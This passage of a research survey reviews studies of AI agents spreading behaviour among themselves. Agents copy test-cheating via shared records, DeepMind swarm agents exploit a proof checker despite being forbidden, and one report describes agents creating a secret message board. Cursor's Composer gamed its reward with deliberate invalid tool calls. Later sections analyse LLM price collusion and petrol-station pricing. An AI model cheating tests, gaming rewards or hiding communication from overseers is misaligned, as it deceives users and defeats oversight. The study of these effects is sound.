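Vaid studied this in 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked, and most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent could cheat, submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

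Some agents cheated without an earlier example to copy. In teams whose instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. That statement seems to have been the main cause. Among agents with nothing to copy, 30 of the 68 who had read it cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who had not.

The jump to 94% after an accepted cheat came partly from the label marking it as accepted. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat, so removing it from the record may work better than marking it as rejected, though Vaid did not test this.

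A full conversation can carry the cheating to another task, unlike written notes alone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

### Growth from round to round

Vaid built networks of 256 agents to measure the spread through a larger population. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose.

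On the first of two problems, 11% of these agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% did so three rounds later. The growth per round was

(30 / 11)^(1/3) ≈ 1.4

At this rate, cheating doubles about every two rounds. It would reach every agent in fewer than four more rounds, although the spread should slow as fewer honest agents remain.

Copying accounts for only part of this growth. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents, so most of the first 11% could not have copied it. Vaid found another cause in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when the record was empty. Copying still seems to have mattered, because 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No agent cheated on the second programming problem, so the factor of 1.4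 from the first is a poor guide to other problems.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for when cheating grows. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it submits a successful cheat after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen none. If a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats, the agent sees one with probability of about kx and cheats successfully with probability kxθ. Dividing by the share of attempts that pass gives the next share:

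next share of cheats ≈ (k × θ / u) × x

The term in brackets is the propagation factor. Cheating grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the factor is 2 on a hard task that agents solve 25% of the time, and 0.6 on an easy one that they solve 80% of the time. Cheating is more likely to spread on tasks where honest work often fails, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

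Hu and colleagues trained a model to cheat, passed its code to a clean agent, then passed that agent's code to another, and so on. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on hard tasks, several models were still cheating many handovers after the original cheater had left. Cheating also spread when agents shared a memory of past submissions and results.

### Resistant models and early warnings

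The choice of model can completely stop cheats from spreading. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), a developer's own check, ran Anthropic's coding agent 200 times. In those runs, the agent never copied an approved cheat, but it never removed the old one either.

Concluding that one vendor's models are immune would be risky, because OpenAI's models behaved differently in two studies. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 85% of submissions after reading ten examples, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in under 1%, but all the OpenAI models Vaid tested copied. A low rate on the first attempt can also mislead, since GPT-5.5 adopted the cheat in up to 30% of the tasks where it failed at first and could try again.

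Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating if they warn others early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In the large networks, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But once the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the record had no label.

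Warnings also worked against ideas that spread through memory files. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, designed messages that encouraged an agent to adopt a belief, save it and pass it on. In one test, two agents at a time exchanged messages, and the researchers then wiped their chat but left their files. Some beliefs survived ten such handovers. If carriers convert a share p of the agents they meet, the belief spreads when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. For a share of 20%, each carrier would have to meet more than five.

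Harmful beliefs spread less readily than harmless ones, and many changed as they spread. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave nearly complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues had also selected the messages for their ability to spread, so beliefs that arise by accident would probably spread less readily. Their result still matters for resets, because clearing a conversation does not remove a file that the agent will read next time.

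### Google DeepMind's research swarm

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how fast a shared record can spread cheating when nobody plants the first cheat. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and forbade cheating. A program checked each proof and copied every accepted one into a library that all the agents could read.

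Clark (2026) quotes the paper's timeline in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking program, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. The method spread first through the library and later through messages between agents.

This took few agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 9% used the flaw readily and another 5% used it after first refusing. A further 24% objected, and 62% never noticed the cheating before the problems ran out. Among the 38 agents that did notice, objectors outnumbered cheats 24 to 14.

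The objectors posted warnings and filed bug reports, and some stopped work. This did not stop the cheating, because they could not reverse an acceptance and nobody was monitoring the complaints during the run. This fits Vaid's finding that warnings lose most of their effect after a system has accepted a cheat.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and that the open channels that spread the method also let other agents detect it. Removing those channels might not have helped, since agents can make their own. OpenAI's agents did so with a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

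### Copying and coordination

The cheating in the DeepMind swarm spread by copying, as it did in Vaid's experiments, but it was not a joint strategy. Agents gained less from cheating when others also cheated, because each problem went to whichever agent submitted first.

Cahyono's task is harder to classify. Each agent gains when its partner accepts, and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek pairs and 5 of the 15 Gemini pairs began with an open agreement, which is coordination. But the experienced agents kept accepting alongside newcomers that always refused, so by then each was following its own habit.

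A high price should be harder to pass on than a cheat. In the two-firm pricing game, suppose a newcomer reads in a record that 1.925 is a good price and charges it while its rival charges the competitive price of 1.473. The newcomer earns 0.118 instead of the 0.223 it would get by matching its rival, so it has a reason to abandon the advice after one round. If the rival reads the same record and also follows it, each firm earns 0.337 from the start.

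Luo, Schoepflin and Wang's GPT-5 mini agents come closest to this situation, since some earned close to monopoly profits against copies of themselves after reading a record of earlier games. A shared record could therefore let agents coordinate on price after almost no rounds, but it would have to reach competing firms. That could happen if the firms rent their agents from a vendor that pools its customers' experience.

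## Agents retrained while in use

A vendor that pools its customers' experience can also use it to update the model's weights. But according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), most agents run on models whose weights rarely or never change after release. Each update needs training infrastructure and a new round of safety tests, and may make the model lose older skills. Researchers are trying to make updates easier. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that records an agent's live work and uses it to train the agent's model in the background. The service works with any agent that reaches its model through a chat interface.

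### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes programming software, has published an unusually detailed account of such a loop. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*), and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's model Composer writes and edits code on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe one training cycle:

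1. The software logs how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens (fragments of words) of interaction.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version through coding tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its users generate the data for the next cycle.

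The cycle takes about five hours. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect longer waits as agents take on longer tasks. The team keeps the cycle short so that nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make training harder and could reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared old and new versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor does not report how many retraining cycles these gains took.

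Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, has a faster retraining loop. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At that rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

In a simplified example of the reward, the model receives 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so a suggestion is worth making only when p is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

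Live rewards also taught Composer two habits that Cursor didn't want. Composer uses commands called tool calls to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

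Neither habit is a joint strategy, since each copy of Composer gained from it regardless of what the other copies did. Cursor's loop involves one provider learning from its users rather than rival agents learning from each other. It is still useful evidence about timing, because it shows that live experience can change a released model's weights within hours.

### How pooling shortens the wait

A single shop would struggle to run a loop like Cursor's. At 15 minutes per round, it would produce only 20 rounds of data in five hours, and Jackson and colleagues found that live rewards are noisy enough to require large batches. Pooling solves this problem:

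time to collect the data = rounds needed × round length / number of markets sharing data

Tran and Yu's training runs used about 100,000 rounds. At 15 minutes per round, one market would take nearly three years to produce that many, while 1,000 markets together would take about 25 hours.

The formula has a limit because some lessons require consecutive rounds. A model can learn that a price cut provokes retaliation only from a record that includes both the cut and the rival's later response. If that record must span 16 rounds, each batch takes at least four hours to collect, however many markets contribute. A model trained on pooled data also learns a general way of pricing, and may learn little about how a particular competitor behaves.

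An update changes every agent on the new weights at the same time. A bad habit therefore doesn't have to spread from agent to agent, as the cheating did in Vaid's networks, and a correction can reach every agent just as quickly. If two competing shops rent the same model, an update changes both shops' agents at once. A vendor can limit how many agents change together by giving the new version to only some customers at first, which also lets it compare the old and new versions.

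### Training against different rivals

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fine-tuned rival agents on live interaction with each other. The closest evidence comes from simulations. The most informative is Tran and Yu's October 2026 audit, which uses forced price cuts to test for enforcement.

Tran and Yu checked the audit in two ways. They instructed a model to punish price cuts, and the audit detected the punishment. They also ran agents that considered only the current round's profit, and so had no reason to punish, to measure prices and reactions without enforcement.

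The main model was a version of Qwen3, an open language model, with 0.6 billion weights. In each training step, it played groups of eight 16-round sessions. Training made the model more likely to choose a price again if the profits in that round and later ones beat the group's average.

**Against copies of itself.** Before training, the model charged an average of about 7.40 for a product that cost it 1, and earned 13% of the competitive profit. Within 50 training steps against a copy of itself, its prices fell to about the competitive level. All but 2 of the final version's 8,000 test prices were 1.50, which is 2% above the competitive price of 1.47.

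However, the model had learned to add a fixed markup rather than to compete. It did not react when its rival cut the price by 10%. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, it still added 0.50 to its cost, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. Copies rarely undercut each other systematically, so training did little to teach the model how to respond to undercutting. Once all eight sessions in a group chose the same price, no price beat the average, and learning stopped.

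Those 50 steps contained 25,600 rounds, which would take a single market about nine months at 15 minutes per round. Each step used 32 sessions, so if 32 markets each supplied one, a step would take four hours and all 50 would take just over eight days. The computing took about an hour. A real market would be harder to learn from, because a vendor can't replay the same situation eight times.

Against a tit-for-tat rival, a price cut wins extra customers for one round, then the rival copies it, so the model does best by keeping its price high. It learned to do this in all three runs. When the training counted only the current round's profit, the model instead undercut its rival until prices were competitive. The rival never cut its price first, so even the model that kept prices high never learned to respond to a cut.

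**Against a rival that cheated.** This rival normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third round on it cut its price by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds. It stopped cheating, for ten rounds, only if the model answered a cut with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the rival's cut price and the competitive price. A price war cost the model 27% of one round's competitive profit, but over a full session this strategy earned about 5% more than matching the cuts. The model didn't learn to start price wars in any of the nine runs, and learned to match the rival's price instead.

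Matching was enough to enforce high prices in some runs when the model later met a copy of itself:

| Trained against | Usual price with a copy | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | None | No, prices are already near competitive |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | None | Yes, in all 3 runs |
| The cheating rival | 2.00 | Usually matches it | No in 4 of 9 runs |

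In two of the other five runs against the cheating rival, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Because there were only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three of nine runs with other or larger models also produced enforcement.

If these results carry over to live retraining, what an agent learns depends heavily on its customers' competitors. A vendor whose customers mostly compete with each other would be training the model against itself, which lowered prices in the simulations. If competitors match prices or repeatedly undercut, training could teach the model to keep prices high. The simulations used small models and two firms, so these results are only a rough guide.

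### Training reinforces what the model already tries

The price war would have been profitable, but the model almost never used it. In each of the nine runs, it did so 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion weights, used it in at most 1.5% of their responses.

Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, did find the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they used thirty times as many rounds as the language model. With a number of rounds closer to the language model's, they found it in only one of 50 runs.

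Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned to respond with price wars in all four runs, and by the end they made up 30% to 58% of its own responses. But in three of the four runs, copies of the model fought price wars mainly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced them, and a 10% cut from the copies' usual price was still profitable.

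Retraining is therefore likely to strengthen a harmful strategy quickly if the model already uses it often, and slowly if the model has to discover it. The logs could contain examples of a strategy the model hasn't discovered, for instance if shop managers override the model and start price wars themselves.

Text in the prompt can still override what a model learned in training. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained versions of the small Qwen3 model, 12 versions charged exactly that price in at least 90% of rounds.

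Of the nine pricing agents that received just a prompt, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

Fish and colleagues treated a price that follows the rival's previous one as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu also found this pattern in an agent whose objective covered only the current round, which further weakens the evidence for punishment.

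### Retraining the instructions

A vendor can get some of the effects of retraining by rewriting an agent's instructions without changing its weights. Tian (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*. Two GPT-5.2 agents, each selling one product, played 30 rounds in each of four markets. Another language model then read both agents' records and revised their shared instructions. Tian repeated this three times and forbade the revising model to name specific prices or hide messages in the instructions.

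The revisions added increasingly detailed advice:

- **After the first,** the agents were to judge their price relative to their rival's, test new prices in steps, and go back if sales suddenly dropped.
- **After the second,** they were to raise prices when the rival's prices drifted upward, keep a steady gap, and wait for at least two observations before reacting to a bad result.
- **After the third,** they were to avoid ties and avoid being the most expensive. They were usually to price clearly below the leader, and to stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results.

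Some of this advice could help sustain high prices. When a seller follows its rival's price increases, the rival can raise prices more safely, and waiting before reacting makes a price war less likely. But an instruction to undercut the leader could just as well push prices down, because two sellers can't both be cheaper than the other.

The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any revision. Optimisation made their prices steadier and brought each firm's profit closer to its monopoly level, significantly so after the third revision (p = 0.03). Total profit did not change significantly. The steadier pricing carried over to four new markets with different demand, so the instructions were not just tuned to the original markets. Tian did not force any price cuts, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the agents would have punished them.

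The three revisions together used 360 rounds of play, compared with about 100,000 for Tran and Yu's weight training. They would take less than a day at 15 minutes per round with the four markets running in parallel. A vendor could also combine such revisions with weight training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use the experience they keep in their context.

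### One model advising both sellers

In Tian's experiment, a single optimiser learned from both competitors. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses mathematically what can happen when a vendor updates a model's weights using data from both competitors.

Two sellers each ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its advice. In Cao and Hu's main example, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

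In each round, the model internally favours high prices with a probability called its propensity, and low prices otherwise. Each seller then receives a recommendation that matches the favoured price level with a probability called output fidelity. The vendor periodically compares average profits after high-price and low-price recommendations, and retrains the model towards the more profitable kind.

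The comparison can mislead the vendor, because a seller that receives high-price advice probably has a rival that received it too. With a propensity of 50%, the formulas give these average profits:

| Output fidelity | After high-price advice | After low-price advice | Retraining favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.37 | 2.63 | Low prices |
| 85% | 2.62 | 2.38 | High prices |

Douglas and colleagues found the same error in bandit programs that happened to raise and lower prices together. Here the shared model causes the correlation.

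The critical fidelity is (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2, where r is half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price. In the example r is 1.5, which gives 79%. Below this level, retraining always leads to low prices in the long run, while above it the outcome depends on the model's starting propensity. At 85% fidelity, with large batches, a model that starts with a propensity above about 15% moves towards a propensity of 85%, at which both sellers charge the high price in 61% of rounds. A model that starts below about 15% learns to recommend low prices. Cao and Hu point out that firms often reduce a model's randomness to get consistent advice, which raises its fidelity.

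The retraining schedule matters because small batches are noisy. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, starting from a propensity of 50% with 85% fidelity. The model settled on high prices in 15% of runs when they retrained it after every round, 70% after every 4 rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64. With small batches, a series of unlucky outcomes could push the propensity for high prices too low to recover. For a model that starts below the 15% propensity threshold, larger batches make low prices more certain.

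Cao and Hu argue that rare retraining increases the risk, because major providers collect large batches of data in the 6 to 12 months between model releases. But a vendor with many customers can collect a large batch quickly. If its agents set prices every 15 minutes in 100 markets, they produce 2,000 rounds in five hours, so frequent retraining would not bring back the noise that protects customers.

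Frequent retraining would also bring high prices sooner. With Cao and Hu's step sizes and large batches, the propensity rises from 50% to 70% in about ten retrainings, which would take five to ten years on the usual release schedule but about two days on a five-hour cycle. The step sizes are assumed, so these figures illustrate the effect of the schedule rather than predict how fast a real model would change.

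The least certain assumption is that vendors train on sellers' profits. Cao and Hu note that some providers keep users' conversations for training by default, and suggest that a seller's continued use of the advice could stand in for profit data. But a seller may keep using a model for reasons unrelated to profit, and training a general model to be helpful is different from training it to raise one industry's profits.

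In this theory, too, nothing enforces the high prices, because the sellers have no record of past prices and so nobody can retaliate against a seller that ignores the advice and undercuts. In the June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu call the outcome "supracompetitive pricing" instead of collusion. They conclude that using different AI providers, adding randomness to recommendations, or having sellers follow them less often would push prices back towards the competitive level.

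## Automated pricing in real markets

Some of the best evidence on pricing software outside simulations comes from petrol stations. They sell nearly identical products and change their prices often, and several countries publish every price. In Germany, a station must report each change to a public database within a minute. Economists can therefore track rival stations' prices for years, although they can't see what software, if any, sets them.

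### German stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this database to study about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. According to trade publications, self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought it, so the economists inferred adoption from the prices. They looked for sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. This gave 3,323 adopters, and over half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017.

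Stations that adopted pricing software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations could be misleading. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a head office's decision to support the software does not depend on conditions at one site.

Adopting the pricing software raised the average margin, the price minus tax and wholesale cost, by 0.8 cents per litre, or about 9%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant increase. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, if both did. The increase probably came from weaker competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

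The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Only about 100 postcodes had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval around the 38% runs from roughly 10% to 66%. In a 2023 summary of a later version, which used four signs of adoption, Clark and Ershov put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% where every station adopted. In a 2024 webinar for MSI, a marketing research institute, Ershov put the increase where every station adopted at 30%. In the version published in 2024, Assad, Clark and colleagues still found an increase only where all the stations in a small market had adopted.

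The increase was also slow to appear. The 2021 version gives these estimates for postcodes where both stations adopted:

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | Change in chance of matching a price cut within 5 minutes | Change in chance that the dearer station undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | +0.6 (not significant) | +6 points | −3 points (not significant) |
| 7–12 months | +1.2 (borderline) | +8 points | −6 points |
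| Over 12 months | +3.9 | +23 points | −21 points |

Stations became more likely to respond to price cuts with their own, but not more likely to follow price increases. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable. The estimate in the last row is imprecise. Without adoption, the more expensive station undercut its rival on only about 10% of days, so that share could not have fallen by 21 percentage points.

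### Australian retailers without self-learning software

People can learn to coordinate in the same trade. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, Australia, and found a gradual, three-year shift to higher margins. The dominant firms led price changes and ran pricing experiments to create focal points, patterns that rivals could recognise and follow without an agreement. Rahman (2016), in *Learning to coordinate*, a discussion of an earlier draft, adds that the leaders moved a day ahead of the others, under the threat of a price war, and that margins grew by up to 75%.

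A follow-up, *Negotiating Coordination*, describes a five-year transition that raised margins by 30% and led to a federal antitrust case. Repeated price wars punished firms that stopped coordinating and showed each firm what its rivals would accept. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* identifies the market as Melbourne, where six large retailers shared their prices through a private platform.

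If a Perth station set one price a day, three years was about 1,100 rounds. The managers needed so few rounds because they already understood the trade and could work out what a rival meant by raising its price.

### Why German margins rose so soon

German stations' margins rose within a couple of years, much sooner than the simulations that inspired the study imply. Stations that began changing prices more often went from six changes a day to nine, or about 3,300 a year. If each change counts as one round, the 850,000 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' simulations would take about 260 years.

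Assad and colleagues reconcile the two by assuming that a simulated round lasts a few minutes. They note that profits in the simulations changed little for the first 500,000 rounds, which they equate to at least a year. But that many rounds fit into one year only if each lasts about a minute. Frick objects that a round must also include the time customers take to react, and a station sells little petrol in a minute.

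A faster algorithm could narrow the gap. Frick's main programs need 50,000 rounds, which would still take 15 years at nine price changes a day. The quickest ones need 5,000 rounds, or about a year and a half, which fits the German delay. But these quickest programs kept their prices high whatever the rival did, while the German stations matched price cuts.

It is also unclear what kind of algorithm the stations used. The vendor a2i Systems, which has published more detail than most, describes a program that uses a neural network to predict results from prices, sales, traffic and other conditions. It does not mention the deliberate experimentation that Q-learning relies on. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

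Training on past data would also save time. Clark and Ershov report that vendors first train their programs on historical prices, sales and costs, then keep updating them with live data. A program trained this way starts with a good estimate of how customers respond. But the records come from a market where rivals mostly priced by other methods, so the program can't learn from them how a rival's new software will react. The year's delay is consistent with programs still having to learn this after deployment.

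The stations may have been programmed to retaliate rather than learning to do so. A rule that matches every price cut makes undercutting pointless from the first day. Shell introduced a similar policy in Germany in 2015, promising loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Two teams of economists found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards. Assad and colleagues' results hold when they leave out Shell stations, so Shell's promise does not explain the later increase. A matching rule explains a quick rise better than a delayed one, although a delay could occur if rivals took a year to notice that their price cuts no longer won customers.

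A shared supplier could have coordinated the stations directly or pooled their data. If one vendor had served all 3,323 adopters, at nine price changes a day each, it would have collected 850,000 rounds in about a month. It would then be unclear why margins took so long to rise. Nobody outside the industry knows how many German stations shared a vendor. In California, a lawsuit filed in June 2026 accuses station operators of coordinating through one supplier, Kalibrate. The plaintiffs allege that the company discourages its users from pricing below competitors because this would set off a "downward spiral" (Rico, 2026, *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices, lawsuit says*). These are allegations, and the case concerns a different market.

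Managers may have done the learning themselves. Station owners can set goals and minimum prices in the software, although one vendor estimates that 80–90% leave the defaults alone. A head office could also have changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software. Because Assad and colleagues' method relies on brand-level decisions, their estimate of the software's effect would then include the effect of the policy change. A delay of about a year is not surprising if managers were watching how a rival reacted, since managers in Perth took three years.

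Finally, some stations classified as adopters may not have adopted pricing software. Their average reaction time fell only from 64 to 54 minutes after the sudden change in reaction time, a small improvement for software sold on its speed. Random misclassification would usually hide a real effect rather than create one. It would be worse if local competition was already changing and altered both the stations' habits and their margins. Assad and colleagues checked whether stations were merely reacting to a rival's adoption. They found hundreds of postcodes with only one adopter, and their results barely changed when they dropped the 30 or so where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month.

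Q-learning from scratch is the least plausible explanation, since the stations had far too few rounds for it. Matching rules combined with slow adjustment, by managers or by programs that already had a model of demand, fit the timing better. It is impossible to tell from the price data whether managers or programs made the adjustments.

### How a faster firm can raise a slower rival's price

Prices can also rise when only one firm looks beyond its current profit. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) model a firm that commits to a pricing rule it seldom changes and can react before its rival can change price again. The rival maximises only its current profit.

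Suppose the two shops in the two-firm pricing game work at different speeds. The slow shop sets its price at midnight and can't change it for 24 hours. The fast shop starts each day at the monopoly price of 1.925, and its software checks the rival's price at 6 a.m. If the slow shop is also charging at least 1.925, the fast shop leaves its price alone. Otherwise it switches to whatever price earns it the most against the slow shop's price. The demand formula gives the slow shop these profits:

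| Slow shop's price | Profit rate, first 6 hours | Profit rate, next 18 hours | Average over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.237 | 0.281 |

If the slow shop undercuts the fast shop, it profits for six hours, until the fast shop cuts its price to about 1.55 and wins the customers back. The slow shop therefore charges the monopoly price, even though it gives no weight to tomorrow's profits. In this example, the threat of this price cut deters undercutting as long as the fast shop can react within about 13 hours.

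The commitment matters because once the slow shop has posted 1.925, the fast shop is tempted to undercut it for the rest of the day. A slow shop that expected this would not post 1.925. Software that follows a fixed rule without supervision makes the commitment more believable.

The fast shop can also take more than an equal share. If it charges 1.80 and punishes the slow shop for any price below 1.93, it earns 0.391, more than the 0.337 it would earn in an equal cartel. The slow shop earns 0.271, which is slightly more than it could earn by defying the rule and more than the 0.223 it would earn under competition. Brown and MacKay call this coercion and show that it can leave customers worse off than a cartel would.

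If the slow shop knows the rule, it can give in on the first day, but it doesn't have to know. In another version of the model, the slow shop sees only its own prices and profits and moves its price in whichever direction earns more. Because the fast shop quickly follows each cut, lower prices win the slow shop few extra customers, so it gradually raises its price. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, this happens rapidly.

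The theory fits the German data poorly. Assad and colleagues tested an earlier version, which predicts the highest prices when only one firm has the faster technology. They found no significant change in a station's margins when only its rival adopted the technology. Brown and MacKay cite a 2025 petrol study by Byrne and colleagues that supports the theory better. The study examined a retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer observe and respond to rivals' prices quickly, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

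### Differences in speed between online shops

Online shops differ much more in how often they change prices than the German stations did. In a 2023 study of large online retailers, Brown and MacKay found that some updated their prices once a week and others several times an hour. A shop that reprices every half hour can change its prices 336 times for each change by a rival that reprices weekly.

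Sellers can buy faster repricing. One vendor's basic package updates prices hourly, while its premium package reacts within 90 seconds. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon, the company has estimated that it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products. Musolff (2024) found that some independent sellers on Amazon also commit to fixed pricing rules, including ones that undercut a rival and later jump back to a higher price.

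Fast repricing by one firm does little to speed up mutual learning, because each firm must wait to see how the other responds. GPT-5 mini stopped adapting after only 30 rounds, but 30 rounds with a rival that reprices weekly would take seven months. A threat that the rival already understands, however, can work as soon as the rival next changes its price.

### What price data can't separate

A matched price cut looks the same in a public database whether a program learned to retaliate, a programmer wrote the rule, or a manager changed the price manually. Quick, widespread price increases can also happen without self-learning software. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* describes an analysis by Norway's competition authority, which found that fuel chains raise prices sharply several times a week, that most stations follow within hours, and that the pattern keeps margins high. Until 2017,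 the chains raised prices every Monday and Thursday, a schedule that requires no learning.

National averages can also hide the effect. The Dutch competition authority reported in November 2026 that algorithms had not clearly raised pump prices. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM ziet weinig invloed van algoritmes op benzineprijzen* (2026), over half of Dutch stations use rule-based software, but fewer than 10% use software that searches for the best price itself. If stations adopted software independently, both stations would use the self-optimising kind in fewer than 1% of neighbouring pairs. Even if margins rose by 38% in those markets, the average margin would rise by less than 0.4%, so the Dutch result does not contradict the German one.

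In simulations, researchers can test for enforcement by forcing one agent to cut its price and observing how the others respond. This test is hard to reproduce from public records because real fuel stations cut prices for reasons such as a delivery or a quiet afternoon, and their rivals may be reacting to the same events. The German database also lacks sales volumes, so economists can't calculate whether a particular cut was profitable.

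Clark and Ershov recommend a census of which vendor's software each station uses. This would show whether the German increase came from rivals using the same program. Researchers would also need the vendors' records of when each program's settings changed to distinguish the software's learning from managers' decisions.

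## High-frequency trading

The best-documented sudden crash in financial markets came from programs that kept following the strategies they already had. Competing programs on a stock exchange can react to each other within millionths of a second, whereas German petrol stations change their prices about nine times a day. Financial markets would therefore be an obvious place for agents to learn a harmful joint strategy if all they needed was enough rounds.

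### Market making and latency races

A high-frequency trading firm uses software to buy and sell many times a day, and rarely holds much for long. Much of the business is market making, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time. Suppose a firm offers to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. If one investor sells to the firm and another buys from it, the firm earns 2p and ends up holding no shares.

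A firm that offers a share at £10.01 risks its offer going out of date. If news makes the share worth £10.04, anyone who accepts the offer gains 3p at the firm's expense. The firm rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

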